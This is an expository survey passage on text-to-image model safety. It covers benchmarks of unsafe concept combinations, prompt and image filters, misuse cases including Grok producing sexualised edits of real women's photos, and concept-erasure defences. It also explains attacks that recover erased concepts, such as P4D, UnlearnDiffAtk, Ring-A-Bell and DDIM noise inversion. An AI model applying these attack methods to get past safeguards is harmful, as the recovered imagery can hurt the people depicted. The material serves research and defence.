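Sometimes no part of a request is unsafe. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, studied pairs of concepts that are harmless alone but convey something harmful in the same picture. A syringe and white powder, for example, suggest drug use. If $F$ returns 1 for safe content and 0 for unsafe content, and $G(v_1 \oplus v_2)$ is the picture that a model makes from the two concepts, then

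$$F(v_1)=1, \quad F(v_2)=1, \quad F\big(G(v_1 \oplus v_2)\big)=0.$$

The TwoHamsters test set pairs concepts that are safe alone but unsafe together, so a filter that checks for unsafe concepts one at a time misses them. It is named after hamsters, which live peacefully alone but fight when housed together. The set has 51 pairs in six categories, such as hate speech and restricted goods, and about 20,000 prompts. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested 13 models and calculated a defence rate, the share of prompts that did not produce a picture with both concepts and the unsafe meaning.

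| Model | Defence rate | Pictures showing both concepts | Unsafe share of those pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 58.5% | 48.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-image-2, text prompts | 16.0% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| FLUX.1 | 1.6% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has the best defence rate of the three mainly because it often failed to draw both concepts. When it drew both, the image was usually unsafe. A model that follows prompts more faithfully also draws more harmful combinations, unless its developer adds a safeguard that checks the whole scene.

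FLUX.1's score is high partly because of how the test set was built. Zhang, Liang and colleagues generated a picture for each candidate prompt with FLUX.1, kept the prompts for which an automatic check found the right concepts, and had experts remove those whose pictures lacked the intended meaning. A model will naturally score close to 100% on prompts chosen because it had succeeded on them. This problem affects the GPT-image-2 result less. Some of the pairs are also debatable. For example, a child in an arcade counts as underage gambling, but a service that refused every such request would frustrate many parents.

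Existing filters gave uneven protection. The 2022 safety checker caught none of the unsafe combinations, and Q16 caught 52.9%. A text classifier applied to the prompts caught 83.1%, and together with Q16 it caught 92.1%, but the published accuracy and precision imply that the two together also flagged about 35% of the safe examples. Further training raised the share of unsafe pictures that one image classifier caught from 21.5% to 90.6% when the training data included the same pairs, but it caught only 68.3% with new pairs. New memes and associations keep appearing, so a developer cannot list every harmful combination in advance.

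### How the count changes the result

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compared five existing attacks, including SneakyPrompt, on the same 400 harmful requests and seven open models. GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, the classifier of Qu and colleagues checked the images, and GPT-4o judged whether the images that passed both checks were harmful. No attack succeeded more than 8.25% of the time on any model. One attack got 58.5% of its prompts past both checks on one model, but only 7.0% produced a harmful image.

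Five human annotators then voted on each picture, discussing it if there was no majority, and an attack still counted as a success only if they agreed with GPT-4o. This check removes false positives but cannot recover harmful pictures that GPT-4o missed, so it can only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged. The rate fell by at most one percentage point, which suggests that GPT-4o rarely labeled harmless pictures as harmful here.

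*JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin and colleagues, defines a successful attack as one whose picture also matches the original request, but the formula in its supplement leaves this condition out of the success rate. The paper reports the match separately. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SneakyPrompt had a success rate of 7.0%, and about 30% of its pictures matched the request. If the harmful pictures matched no more often than the others, an attacker who wanted a particular harmful picture would succeed only about 2% of the time.

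*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including violence, crime, copyright and politics. For each prompt, annotators recorded which visible elements made the picture risky. A small vision-language model receives this description and checks whether a picture contains those elements, with an accuracy of 91.8%. A prompt counts as successful if at least one of two pictures contains the elements recorded for it.

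Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky pictures for 79.0% of these direct requests. A keyword list cut this to 11.9%, and four filters together to 8.9%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had written the keyword list for the benchmark's categories, which probably explains much of its success. In the tests of Jin and colleagues, a general word list caught only 15.6% of harmful prompts. The benchmark also shares a weakness with TwoHamsters, since its developers kept only prompts that had produced the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1. Those two models' rates, 92.3% and 88.9%, are therefore probably too high for harmful requests in general.

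The filters also failed in different ways when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added attacks. The keyword list missed invented words, but a text classifier caught most of those prompts because their embeddings still resembled unsafe ones. The classifier did worse against indirect descriptions written by a language model. Combining filters was more robust than using any single one, but some attacks still got through.

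| Study | Safeguards | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, five older attacks | Prompt filter and image checker | GPT-4o, then people | At most 8.25% |
| Li and colleagues, open models | Prompt filter only | Two image classifiers | 29.2% or 33.3% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-image-2 | The service's own | Two image classifiers | 26.7% or 40.0% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, four systems | The systems' own | Safety checkers and inspection | 49.3% to 74.0% |
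| Zhang, Liang and colleagues, GPT-image-2 | The service's own | Classifier trained for the purpose | 84.0% |

The two rates for GPT-image-2 differ by more than 40 points and cover different kinds of requests, so neither is the model's overall failure rate. The higher rate is for combinations of harmless things, many of which a person might also let through, and the lower one is for requests that began as openly unsafe prompts.

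Mislabeled test prompts add to the uncertainty. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 supposedly inappropriate prompts, and found that 36.3% were safe or irrelevant. A model that draws a harmless picture from one of these mislabeled prompts appears to have resisted an attack, and a filter that lets the prompt through appears to have failed. Mustafa and colleagues took prompts from I2P for their comparison on Stable Diffusion, but selected ones with clear unsafe intent.

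### Checking the finished picture

An image checker does not depend on the prompt's wording, so in principle it can catch whatever the prompt filter misses. Two audits from late 2026 tested this on openly harmful pictures. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) used an open language model to turn news captions into harmful prompts, then gave the prompts to five open image models without external filters. Eight people rated 1,500 of the pictures, with at least four ratings per picture.

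Prompts for gore produced violent pictures 89.2% of the time. The rates for the other categories were 47.6% for sexual content, 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm. These figures include pictures rated "mild". Excluding those pictures lowers the rate to 38.4% for sexual content and 32.0% for stereotypes, but only to 85.2% for gore. The original news captions produced safe pictures more than 96% of the time in every category, so the raters were not labelling every picture harmful.

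Giakoumoglou and colleagues then ran three moderation tools on the pictures: ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon Rekognition. The tools were usually right when they flagged a picture, but they missed many harmful ones and were particularly poor at recognising stereotypes and hate. Jin and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a test with 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless pictures. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 4.0% of the unsafe pictures and 0.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o did much better, flagging 86.4% of the unsafe pictures and 2.9% of the harmless ones.

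Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, tested a harder kind of picture, hateful scenes in which animals or a toy character replace the people. They started from 65 scenes that two annotators had independently judged hateful, and sent 14,250 queries to image generators. People labelled every picture, and 88.3% of the queries produced a hateful one. GPT-image-2 blocked the most, but it still produced hateful pictures for 66.6% of the text prompts.

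The 88.3% measures how models respond to requests for clearly hateful scenes, not how often ordinary users get such pictures. The annotators had already seen the versions with human characters, which may have made them more sensitive to the meaning, although their instructions required recognisable hateful cues in the generated picture itself. They agreed in 96.0% of cases.

Chu and colleagues tested five detectors on 4,370 of the hateful pictures. GPT-5.5 caught 73.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7%, Q16 57.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5% and LlavaGuard 28.0%. All five missed the same 10.4% of the pictures. Chu and colleagues left out two commercial moderation services because they had flagged none of 30 hateful pictures of humans in a preliminary test. Q16's misses seem to be partly due to its reliance on faces. In pairs of matching scenes, its attention to stereotyped facial features weakened when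 an animal replaced the person.

Chu and colleagues also found two remedies. The first changes the characters back into people before classifying the picture, and the second trains a detector on hateful pictures with non-human characters. On 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless pictures, the two methods reached F1 scores of 0.962 and 0.979, compared with 0.864 for the best existing detector. F1 combines the share of hateful pictures that a detector catches with the share of flagged pictures that are hateful. Most of the failures in this test could therefore be fixed once someone had identified the pattern.

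### What a stricter filter costs

Jin and colleagues also ran the prompt checkers on 10,000 harmless prompts. The last column below is calculated for a hypothetical service where 1% of requests are harmful.

| Prompt checker | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless refusals for each harmful prompt caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 43.8% | 0.14% | 0.3 |
| Azure moderation | 32.4% | 0.24% | 0.7 |
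| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 60 |

The commercial tools miss more than half of the harmful prompts, perhaps because their developers wanted few false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, the prompt filter in the test where no attack succeeded more than 8.25% of the time, would refuse 16 harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. Few companies would accept that in a popular product, so the low success rates in that test may be hard to reproduce in practice. Adding a few examples to the filter's instructions roughly halved the false alarms but made it miss more harmful prompts.

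Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed *SafeGuider* to avoid this trade-off and to narrow the gap between filter and generator. Its filter uses the embedding from the generator's own text encoder, so a change of wording can no longer mislead a separate encoder. The filter focuses on the vector for the marker that the encoder adds at the end of every prompt. This vector can include information from all the words before the marker, and the encoder's later layers give more weight to the meaningful ones, so the vector summarises the prompt. Harmless and adversarial prompts formed distinct groups in this space, and the separation was largest for prompts with added strings of symbols.

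SafeGuider first uses a small three-layer network to classify the summary vector as safe or unsafe. It passes safe prompts to the generator unchanged. For an unsafe prompt, it searches for a modified version that the network classifies as safe and that keeps as much of the original meaning as possible. It uses beam search, which retains several of the best candidates at each stage. The user then receives a safe picture instead of a refusal or a black square.

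Attacks that replaced words succeeded against SafeGuider in 1.34% to 5.48% of cases, and attacks that added symbols succeeded in 0.01% to 1.12%. These ranges include attacks that were absent from the training data. The same attacks succeeded against commercial moderation services in 2.06% to 99.16% of cases. SafeGuider removed 81.7% to 88.5% of sexually explicit content under unfamiliar attacks, and 93.0% to 94.8% of other harmful content.

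Qi and colleagues report that SafeGuider still produced a picture for every harmless prompt, and that image quality remained high. The 100% generation rate does not show that SafeGuider classified every harmless prompt correctly, because it never refuses. If it wrongly classifies a harmless prompt as unsafe, the user still gets a picture, but of something slightly different. This is probably less irritating than a refusal, but also harder to notice.

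Harmless concepts that become unsafe in combination could still be a problem for this approach. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that CLIP places pictures of unsafe combinations close to pictures of their harmless parts, and that the unsafe pictures do not form a clear group. If the same is true of prompts, the summary vector may not show that a combination is unsafe.

### Documented misuse

In the best-known cases of misuse, people wrote the prompts by hand. In January 2024, sexually explicit fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post had more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours, according to The Verge. The news site 404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's Designer, among other tools, and shared ways to reword requests that its filter would otherwise block. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone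 had bypassed its filters, but it strengthened them. If 404 Media's account is right, the prompts were adversarial, but much closer to the low-effort prompts of Mustafa and colleagues than to SneakyPrompt's automated search.

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or with fewer clothes. Grok complied with these plain-language requests, which users often posted in public replies. Extrapolating from a sample of 20,000 pictures, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then announced a block on such edits of real people. The main failure was in policy and basic safeguards, since users had hardly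 any filter to evade.

Hateful pictures have also reached large audiences. Chu and colleagues give examples from TikTok that used apes to mock Black people, one of which had 3.9 million views before it was removed. Misuse also occurs on dark-web forums, where the Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 AI-generated pictures, including more than 3,000 of child abuse. Qi and colleagues, who cite this finding, blame such misuse on both missing safeguards and adversarial prompts, but someone who runs an open model privately has less need for adversarial prompts.

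The European Union has responded with a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement that month, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July. The makers of nudification apps have no reason to filter out requests for nudity, so better prompt filters at mainstream services would not stop these apps.

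## Concept erasure and the optimised prompts that undo it

Since users can remove the filters and checkers from an open model, its developer has to put the protection into the model itself. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 tried the obvious method, removing unwanted pictures from the training data, which took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared the result with version 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts of the I2P test set. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Users also reported that removing the training pictures might have made the model's output worse in general.

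Retraining is too expensive to repeat whenever someone finds another problem. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues instead edited the finished model, using 1,000 small training steps and no new pictures, and the count fell to 134. Within five months, other researchers published ways to circumvent the method, which Gandikota and colleagues had written "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

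### ESD: training the model away from a name

The method is called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, and the only thing it needs is the name of the concept. To erase Van Gogh's style, the developer makes two copies of the model and freezes one. The other copy starts to draw a picture for the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway, which leaves a noisy latent $z_t$. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this latent twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the name contributes. ESD subtracts this difference from the prediction for the empty prompt and trains the second copy to give the result whenever it receives the name:

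$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\big[\epsilon_0(z_t,t)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_0(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_0(z_t,t)\big)\big]\Big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the frozen copy's prediction, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of the copy being trained, $c$ is the encoded name and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. In the earlier guidance example, the prediction was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With $\eta = 1$, ESD's target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction was 2.45, and the erased model's would be 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05 if its prediction for the empty prompt stays the same. The name now steers the picture away from Van Gogh as strongly as it used to steer towards him.

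ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt enters the denoising network, and ESD-u changes the network's other weights. ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style from pictures whose prompts named him and left other painters' styles mostly unchanged, while ESD-u also removed traces of his style from pictures in the style of other painters. ESD-u's wider effect is useful for removing nudity, which can appear in pictures whose prompts never mention it.

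In a user study, 13 participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely another picture was to be by the same person. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly higher than genuine works by a similar artist (3.16). After erasure with ESD-x, the imitations averaged 1.12.

Objects were harder to erase. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time, and the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average. For churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model stopped drawing crosses but still drew the buildings. Erasing one class also lowered average recognition of the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2%. Raising $\eta$ strengthened both the erasure and the damage to other objects. In a test on nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered accuracy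 on ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

### UCE: solving for the new weights directly

In the same year, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn each token's embedding into a key and a value. The developer lists the concepts to erase, $E$, and gives each a harmless substitute, such as "art" for "Van Gogh". A second list, $P$, holds concepts to preserve. UCE then looks for a matrix $W$ that treats "Van Gogh" as the old matrix $W_0$ treated "art" and leaves the preserved concepts as they were:

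$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^{*}\|_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|_2^2 .$$

This is a least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}W_0c_i^{*}c_i^{T}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here is an invented example with one number per embedding. Let $W_0 = 2$, and let the embeddings be 1.0 for "Van Gogh", 0.5 for "art" and 0.8 for "Monet", so the old outputs are 2.0, 1.0 and 1.6. The developer wants to move Van Gogh's output to 1.0, the old output for "art", and keep Monet's at 1.6. The formula gives $W$ = (1.0 × 1.0 + 1.6 × 0.8) / (1.0² + 0.8²) = 1.39. Van Gogh's output drops to 1.39, part of the way to its target, and Monet's drops to 1.11 even though it was meant to be preserved. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so it is much easier to change one concept's output without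 changing the other's, but similar embeddings still affect each other.

On the ten object classes, UCE did much better than ESD-u. Recognition of the erased object fell to 2.6% on average and to 8.4% for churches, while recognition of the other classes stayed at 79.8%. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues also erased up to 1,000 artists at once. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of a model's pictures with those of real photographs; lower is better. The original model scored 14.49, and the score rose to 15.09 with 100 artists erased and 72.40 with 500. They suggested that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well at all. Later work has refined the calculation. *Empty SPACE* (2026), for example, repeats the update several times and returns a sparse matrix, one with many zeros.

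### How the attacks search for a way back

All these scores come from prompts that name the erased object or artist. ESD-x and UCE change how the model responds to a particular embedding, and another text with a different embedding may still lead to the same picture. In 2023, several groups automated the search for such texts. Two of their attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, pose nearly the same problem. They look for a prompt $p'$ under which the erased model predicts the noise as if the concept were still there:

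$$\min_{p'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(z_t,t,p')-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2 .$$

The latent $z_t$ is a noisy version of a picture that shows the concept, such as a painting in Van Gogh's style. If the erased model's predictions match the target closely enough, its finished picture will show the style again.

The attacks differ in where the target comes from. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced P4D, which takes the target from the original model's prediction for the plain prompt, so the attacker needs the weights of both the original and the erased model. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which doesn't need the original model because its target is the noise that the attacker added to the picture. The attack relies on a diffusion model's ability to act as a classifier. The text that helps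 the model remove the noise most accurately is also its best label for the picture. UnlearnDiffAtk reduced the average search time on I2P prompts from about 35 minutes to 26 on one graphics processor.

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) moves the search into the text encoder. The attack takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as landscapes with and without Van Gogh's style, and averages the differences between their embeddings to get a direction that represents the style. It then adds this direction to the embedding of another prompt and looks for words whose embedding is close to the sum. This requires only a text encoder such as CLIP's, so an attacker can prepare the prompts without access to the target model.

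*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes an attack that learns a new embedding for the erased concept from example pictures. The embedding does not have to match any existing word, which gives the search more freedom. However, the attacker has to feed the embedding directly into the model, which a hosted service would not normally allow.

### How often the erased concept came back

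Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with concepts erased, using 50 prompts for each concept. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the erased style or object.

| Erased concept and method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style, ESD | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style, UCE | 62% | 98% | 94% |
| Church, ESD | 14% | 56% | 60% |
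| Parachute, ESD | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Garbage truck, ESD | 2% | 20% | 24% |

UCE erased objects more cleanly than ESD in its developers' tests, but here it left Van Gogh's style in 62% of cases before any attack. The style rates count a picture only if a classifier ranks Van Gogh first among 129 styles. If a top-three ranking counts, ESD's rate is 16% without an attack and 76% with UnlearnDiffAtk.

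Chin and colleagues reported similar rates for P4D against ESD, 57% for cars and 73% for French horns, but their counting method favoured the attack. They made three pictures per prompt, counted a success if any of them showed the object, and combined the results of two versions of the attack. For cars, the separate versions reached 35% and 40%, while inserting random words into the prompts brought the car back in 23% of cases. Some of the success therefore came from extra tries and changed wording rather than optimisation. The French horn test was also narrow because it used only one prompt, with many different seeds.

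A low attack success rate can mean that the search for prompts was weak. Chin and colleagues also tested P4D against Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers denoising away from unsafe content. In a test on nudity, one version of the attack succeeded only 26% of the time against the defence's strictest setting. When they turned the defence off during the search and on again for the final test, the rate was 41%. The defence had made bad prompts harder to find but had not stopped them from working.

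All these experiments are somewhat artificial, because anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of attacking an erased copy. They are best read as tests of how well erasure would protect a model if its developer released only the erased version.

### Erasing what the attacks find

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counters the attack by running it during erasure. Its method, AdvUnlearn, adapts adversarial training from image classifiers. An inner loop searches for a prompt $c^*$ that brings the concept back in the current model. An outer loop then applies ESD's objective to $c^*$ instead of the concept's name, and the two loops alternate as the model changes.

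The simplest version lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity from 73.24% with ordinary ESD to 43.48%. It also raised the FID from 18.18 to 26.48, against 16.7 for the original model, and pictures for harmless prompts looked clearly less realistic. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a set of harmless prompts $\tilde c$:

$$\ell(\theta)=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_0(z_t,t,\tilde c)\big\|_2^2 .$$

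They also trained the text encoder instead of the denoising network. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) notes that erasing concepts in the text encoder had resisted attacks best. A developer can reuse the retrained encoder in other diffusion models without repeating the training.

RECE applies the same idea to UCE. According to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), it alternates a closed-form edit with the calculation of an embedding that would bring the concept back. In tests on nudity reported in *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell from 33.1% against UCE to 13.4% against RECE, but P4D's fell only from 93.6% to 87.3%. Image quality worsened slightly, with FID rising from 17.10 to 17.61.

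STEREO searches more thoroughly for prompts that recover the erased concept. According to Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, it first searches repeatedly for such prompts, then changes the weights to suppress what the search has found. In their test on nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 92% of cases against ESD and 8% against STEREO. The earlier studies of UnlearnDiffAtk and AdvUnlearn reported rates of 76% and 73% for ESD, so results for the same attack on the same method can differ by almost 20 points.

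STEREO's robustness came with large side effects. Chatthee and colleagues measured them with CMMD, which here compares an erased model's pictures with the original model's for the same everyday captions. ESD scored 13.94 and STEREO 139.47, where a higher score means a larger change. Li, Li and colleagues found almost no difference between the two in FID (18.18 for ESD and 18.27 for STEREO). The measures may disagree because FID uses real photographs as its reference, so a model whose pictures have changed a great deal can still get a good FID if the pictures remain realistic. The two groups may also have run STEREO differently.

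### AEGIS and the centre of a concept

Li, Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods are wrong to start from a concept's name, because a concept is a cluster of related words and its name may lie near the edge. When they erased the word "nudity" with ESD, the model's predictions changed a lot for that word and its closest synonym, but little for three other related words. An attack can then find a text nearer the middle of the cluster.

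AEGIS first optimises an embedding to lie close to this centre. It uses the embedding in place of the concept's name when it calculates ESD's target, and it trains the model to give that target for adversarial prompts, as AdvUnlearn does. It has no set of harmless prompts to preserve. Instead, it penalises every change to the weights and corrects the training step when erasure and preservation pull in opposite directions. If $g_e$ is the gradient of the erasure objective and $g_r$ that of the penalty, the corrected gradient is

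$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|_2^2}\,g_r\qquad\text{when }\langle g_e,g_r\rangle<0 .$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_e = (3, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$. Their inner product is −1, so with $\omega = 1$ the corrected gradient is (3, 0). Training still changes the first weight but no longer pushes the second one further from its original value. AEGIS starts with $\omega = 0$ and raises it gradually, so erasure takes priority in the first steps.

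The table shows the results of Li, Li and colleagues for churches. The first row shows the original model. Scissorhands is another erasure method.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | 70% | 60% | 58% | 20.95 |
| RECE | 62% | 54% | 42% | 18.83 |
| AdvUnlearn | 62% | 58% | 30% | 20.32 |
| STEREO | 42% | 28% | 18% | 20.57 |
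| Scissorhands | 32% | 6% | 0% | 68.02 |
| AEGIS | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.06 |

Scissorhands resisted the attacks about as well as AEGIS but ruined the model's other pictures. AEGIS kept the FID within 2.4 points of the original and beat STEREO on every measure in the table. The comparison puts AdvUnlearn at a disadvantage, because Li, Li and colleagues applied all the methods to the denoising network, whereas AdvUnlearn works best on the text encoder. If they used 50 prompts, as Zhang, Jia and colleagues did, the four-point gap between AEGIS and Scissorhands under P4D is a difference of two prompts.

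For Van Gogh's style, AEGIS had attack success rates of 36%, 12% and 10% under the three attacks, with an FID of 17.25. STEREO had 48%, 30% and 24%, with an FID of 20.42. The church results are a better guide than these, because the Van Gogh results include three pairs of other methods in which both methods have exactly the same rate under P4D and exactly the same rate under UnlearnDiffAtk, which looks like a copying error.

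Most of the robustness came from the optimised embedding. In a test on nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8.45% of the time against the full method and 52.11% without that embedding, while the FID hardly changed. AEGIS was less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate there rose to 26.76% for nudity and 16% for churches. All three attacks change only the text, so the results do not cover an attacker who optimises the starting noise.

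### Why robust erasure damages other pictures

The one-number example for UCE also shows how making erasure more robust can distort concepts the developer wants to keep. Suppose an attacker finds a text with an embedding of 0.9 that still produces Van Gogh's style, and the developer adds it to the list of concepts to erase, with the same target output of 1.0. The new solution is $W$ = (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.28) / (1.0 + 0.81 + 0.64) = 1.30. Van Gogh's output moves from 1.39 to 1.30, closer to the target. Monet's output moves from 1.11 to 1.04, further from the 1.6 that the developer wanted to keep.

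Something similar probably happens with visual features. Churches share walls, towers and arched windows with many other buildings. ESD could remove the crosses without much harm to anything else, but it left most of the church. A method that blocks every description of a church has to change how the model draws those shared parts, which can also affect other buildings.

A set of harmless prompts mainly preserves a model's handling of the concepts in that set. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced AEGIS's weight penalty with such a set, the FID worsened from 17.43 to 18.15. They think a small set cannot represent everything the original model learned and might reintroduce parts of the erased concept.

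More thorough searches also take more computing time, so AdvUnlearn uses only one random noise sample for each step of its search. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of shortcut on a model with Van Gogh's style half erased, scoring how closely the pictures recovered by each search matched the style. A search with 100 noise samples scored 27.27 and one with 10 scored 27.24, but a search that reused a single sample scored only 24.77. A weak search misses some of what is left of the concept, so the training does not remove it. Their method, S-GRACE, uses a single sample and adds a term that keeps the search close to the concept's meaning. This raised the score to 26.69 for Van Gogh, but only from 23.95 to 24.08 for churches. S-GRACE erases a concept in four minutes.

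The usual quality tests may also miss the worst damage, because they use everyday captions that rarely mention a painter or a celebrity. Chatthee and colleagues checked 50 other artistic styles and 50 other celebrities, and found that methods which preserve everyday scenes can still distort concepts similar to the erased one, such as Will Smith after the erasure of Barack Obama. Their own method limits how far the erased concept can move. The key and value vectors for "Van Gogh" must turn away from their old direction but keep at least 40% of their original similarity to a general concept such as "painting". In the test on nudity, their method had a CMMD of 1.43, about a hundredth of STEREO's, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 83% of the time.

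Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. In a preliminary test, Chatthee and colleagues also erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse from FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture. After erasure with ESD, a classifier found none of the erased concepts, but the CMMD was 1,512 and Donald Duck had changed along with Mickey Mouse. UCE did less damage, with a CMMD of 268, but left the concepts recognisable in 33% of pictures. Their own method had a CMMD of 240 and a recognition rate of 1%.

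## Starting noise optimised to bring an erased concept back

The attacks on concept erasure described so far change the text and leave the starting noise to chance. But the noise also affects whether an erased concept appears, even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran 200 prompts through several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been modified to erase nudity. They used one fixed seed per prompt, then 20 others. For prompts that produced no nudity with the first seed, nudity appeared in 7% of the later images after erasure with ESD, 25% with UCE and 55% with Forget-Me-Not (FMN), which had erased very little to begin with. The rate for SalUn, the best method, was 1%.

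ESD's overall failure rate was similar with one seed (14.0%) and with 20 (12.75%). A single-seed test can therefore estimate the average rate fairly well, but it cannot show that a particular prompt is safe.

Someone who controls the starting noise can choose it deliberately instead of relying on a random draw. They can take a picture that shows the erased concept, use DDIM inversion, a routine image-editing tool, to calculate a starting noise that leads to that picture, and then adjust the noise further.

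### Running DDIM backwards

A DDIM step turns the latent $z_t$ into the slightly cleaner $z_{t-1}$. Solving the step's two formulas for $z_t$ gives the reverse step:

$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c),\qquad a_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}},\qquad b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} .$$

The difficulty is that $z_t$ appears on both sides. The network would have to see the noisier latent in order to predict its noise, but that latent is what the formula is supposed to find. DDIM inversion gives the network the latent it already has:

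$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\approx\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,c).$$

Xiang and colleagues use this version in *TINA+*. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) keeps the step number at $t$ and replaces only the latent. Both versions assume that neighbouring latents are similar, which works well when the steps are small.

In the earlier DDIM example, one step took an entry from 1.0 to 1.1 while $\bar\alpha$ rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and the network predicted a noise value of 0.5. Reversing the step uses $a_t$ = 0.75 and $b_t$ = 0.35, so the exact calculation returns 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the network predicts 0.6 for the substitute latent, the result is 1.035. Such errors add up over the run and get worse with few steps or strong guidance. They also build up when the inversion runs without a prompt, so Xiang and colleagues added a correction procedure to their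 *TINA* attack.

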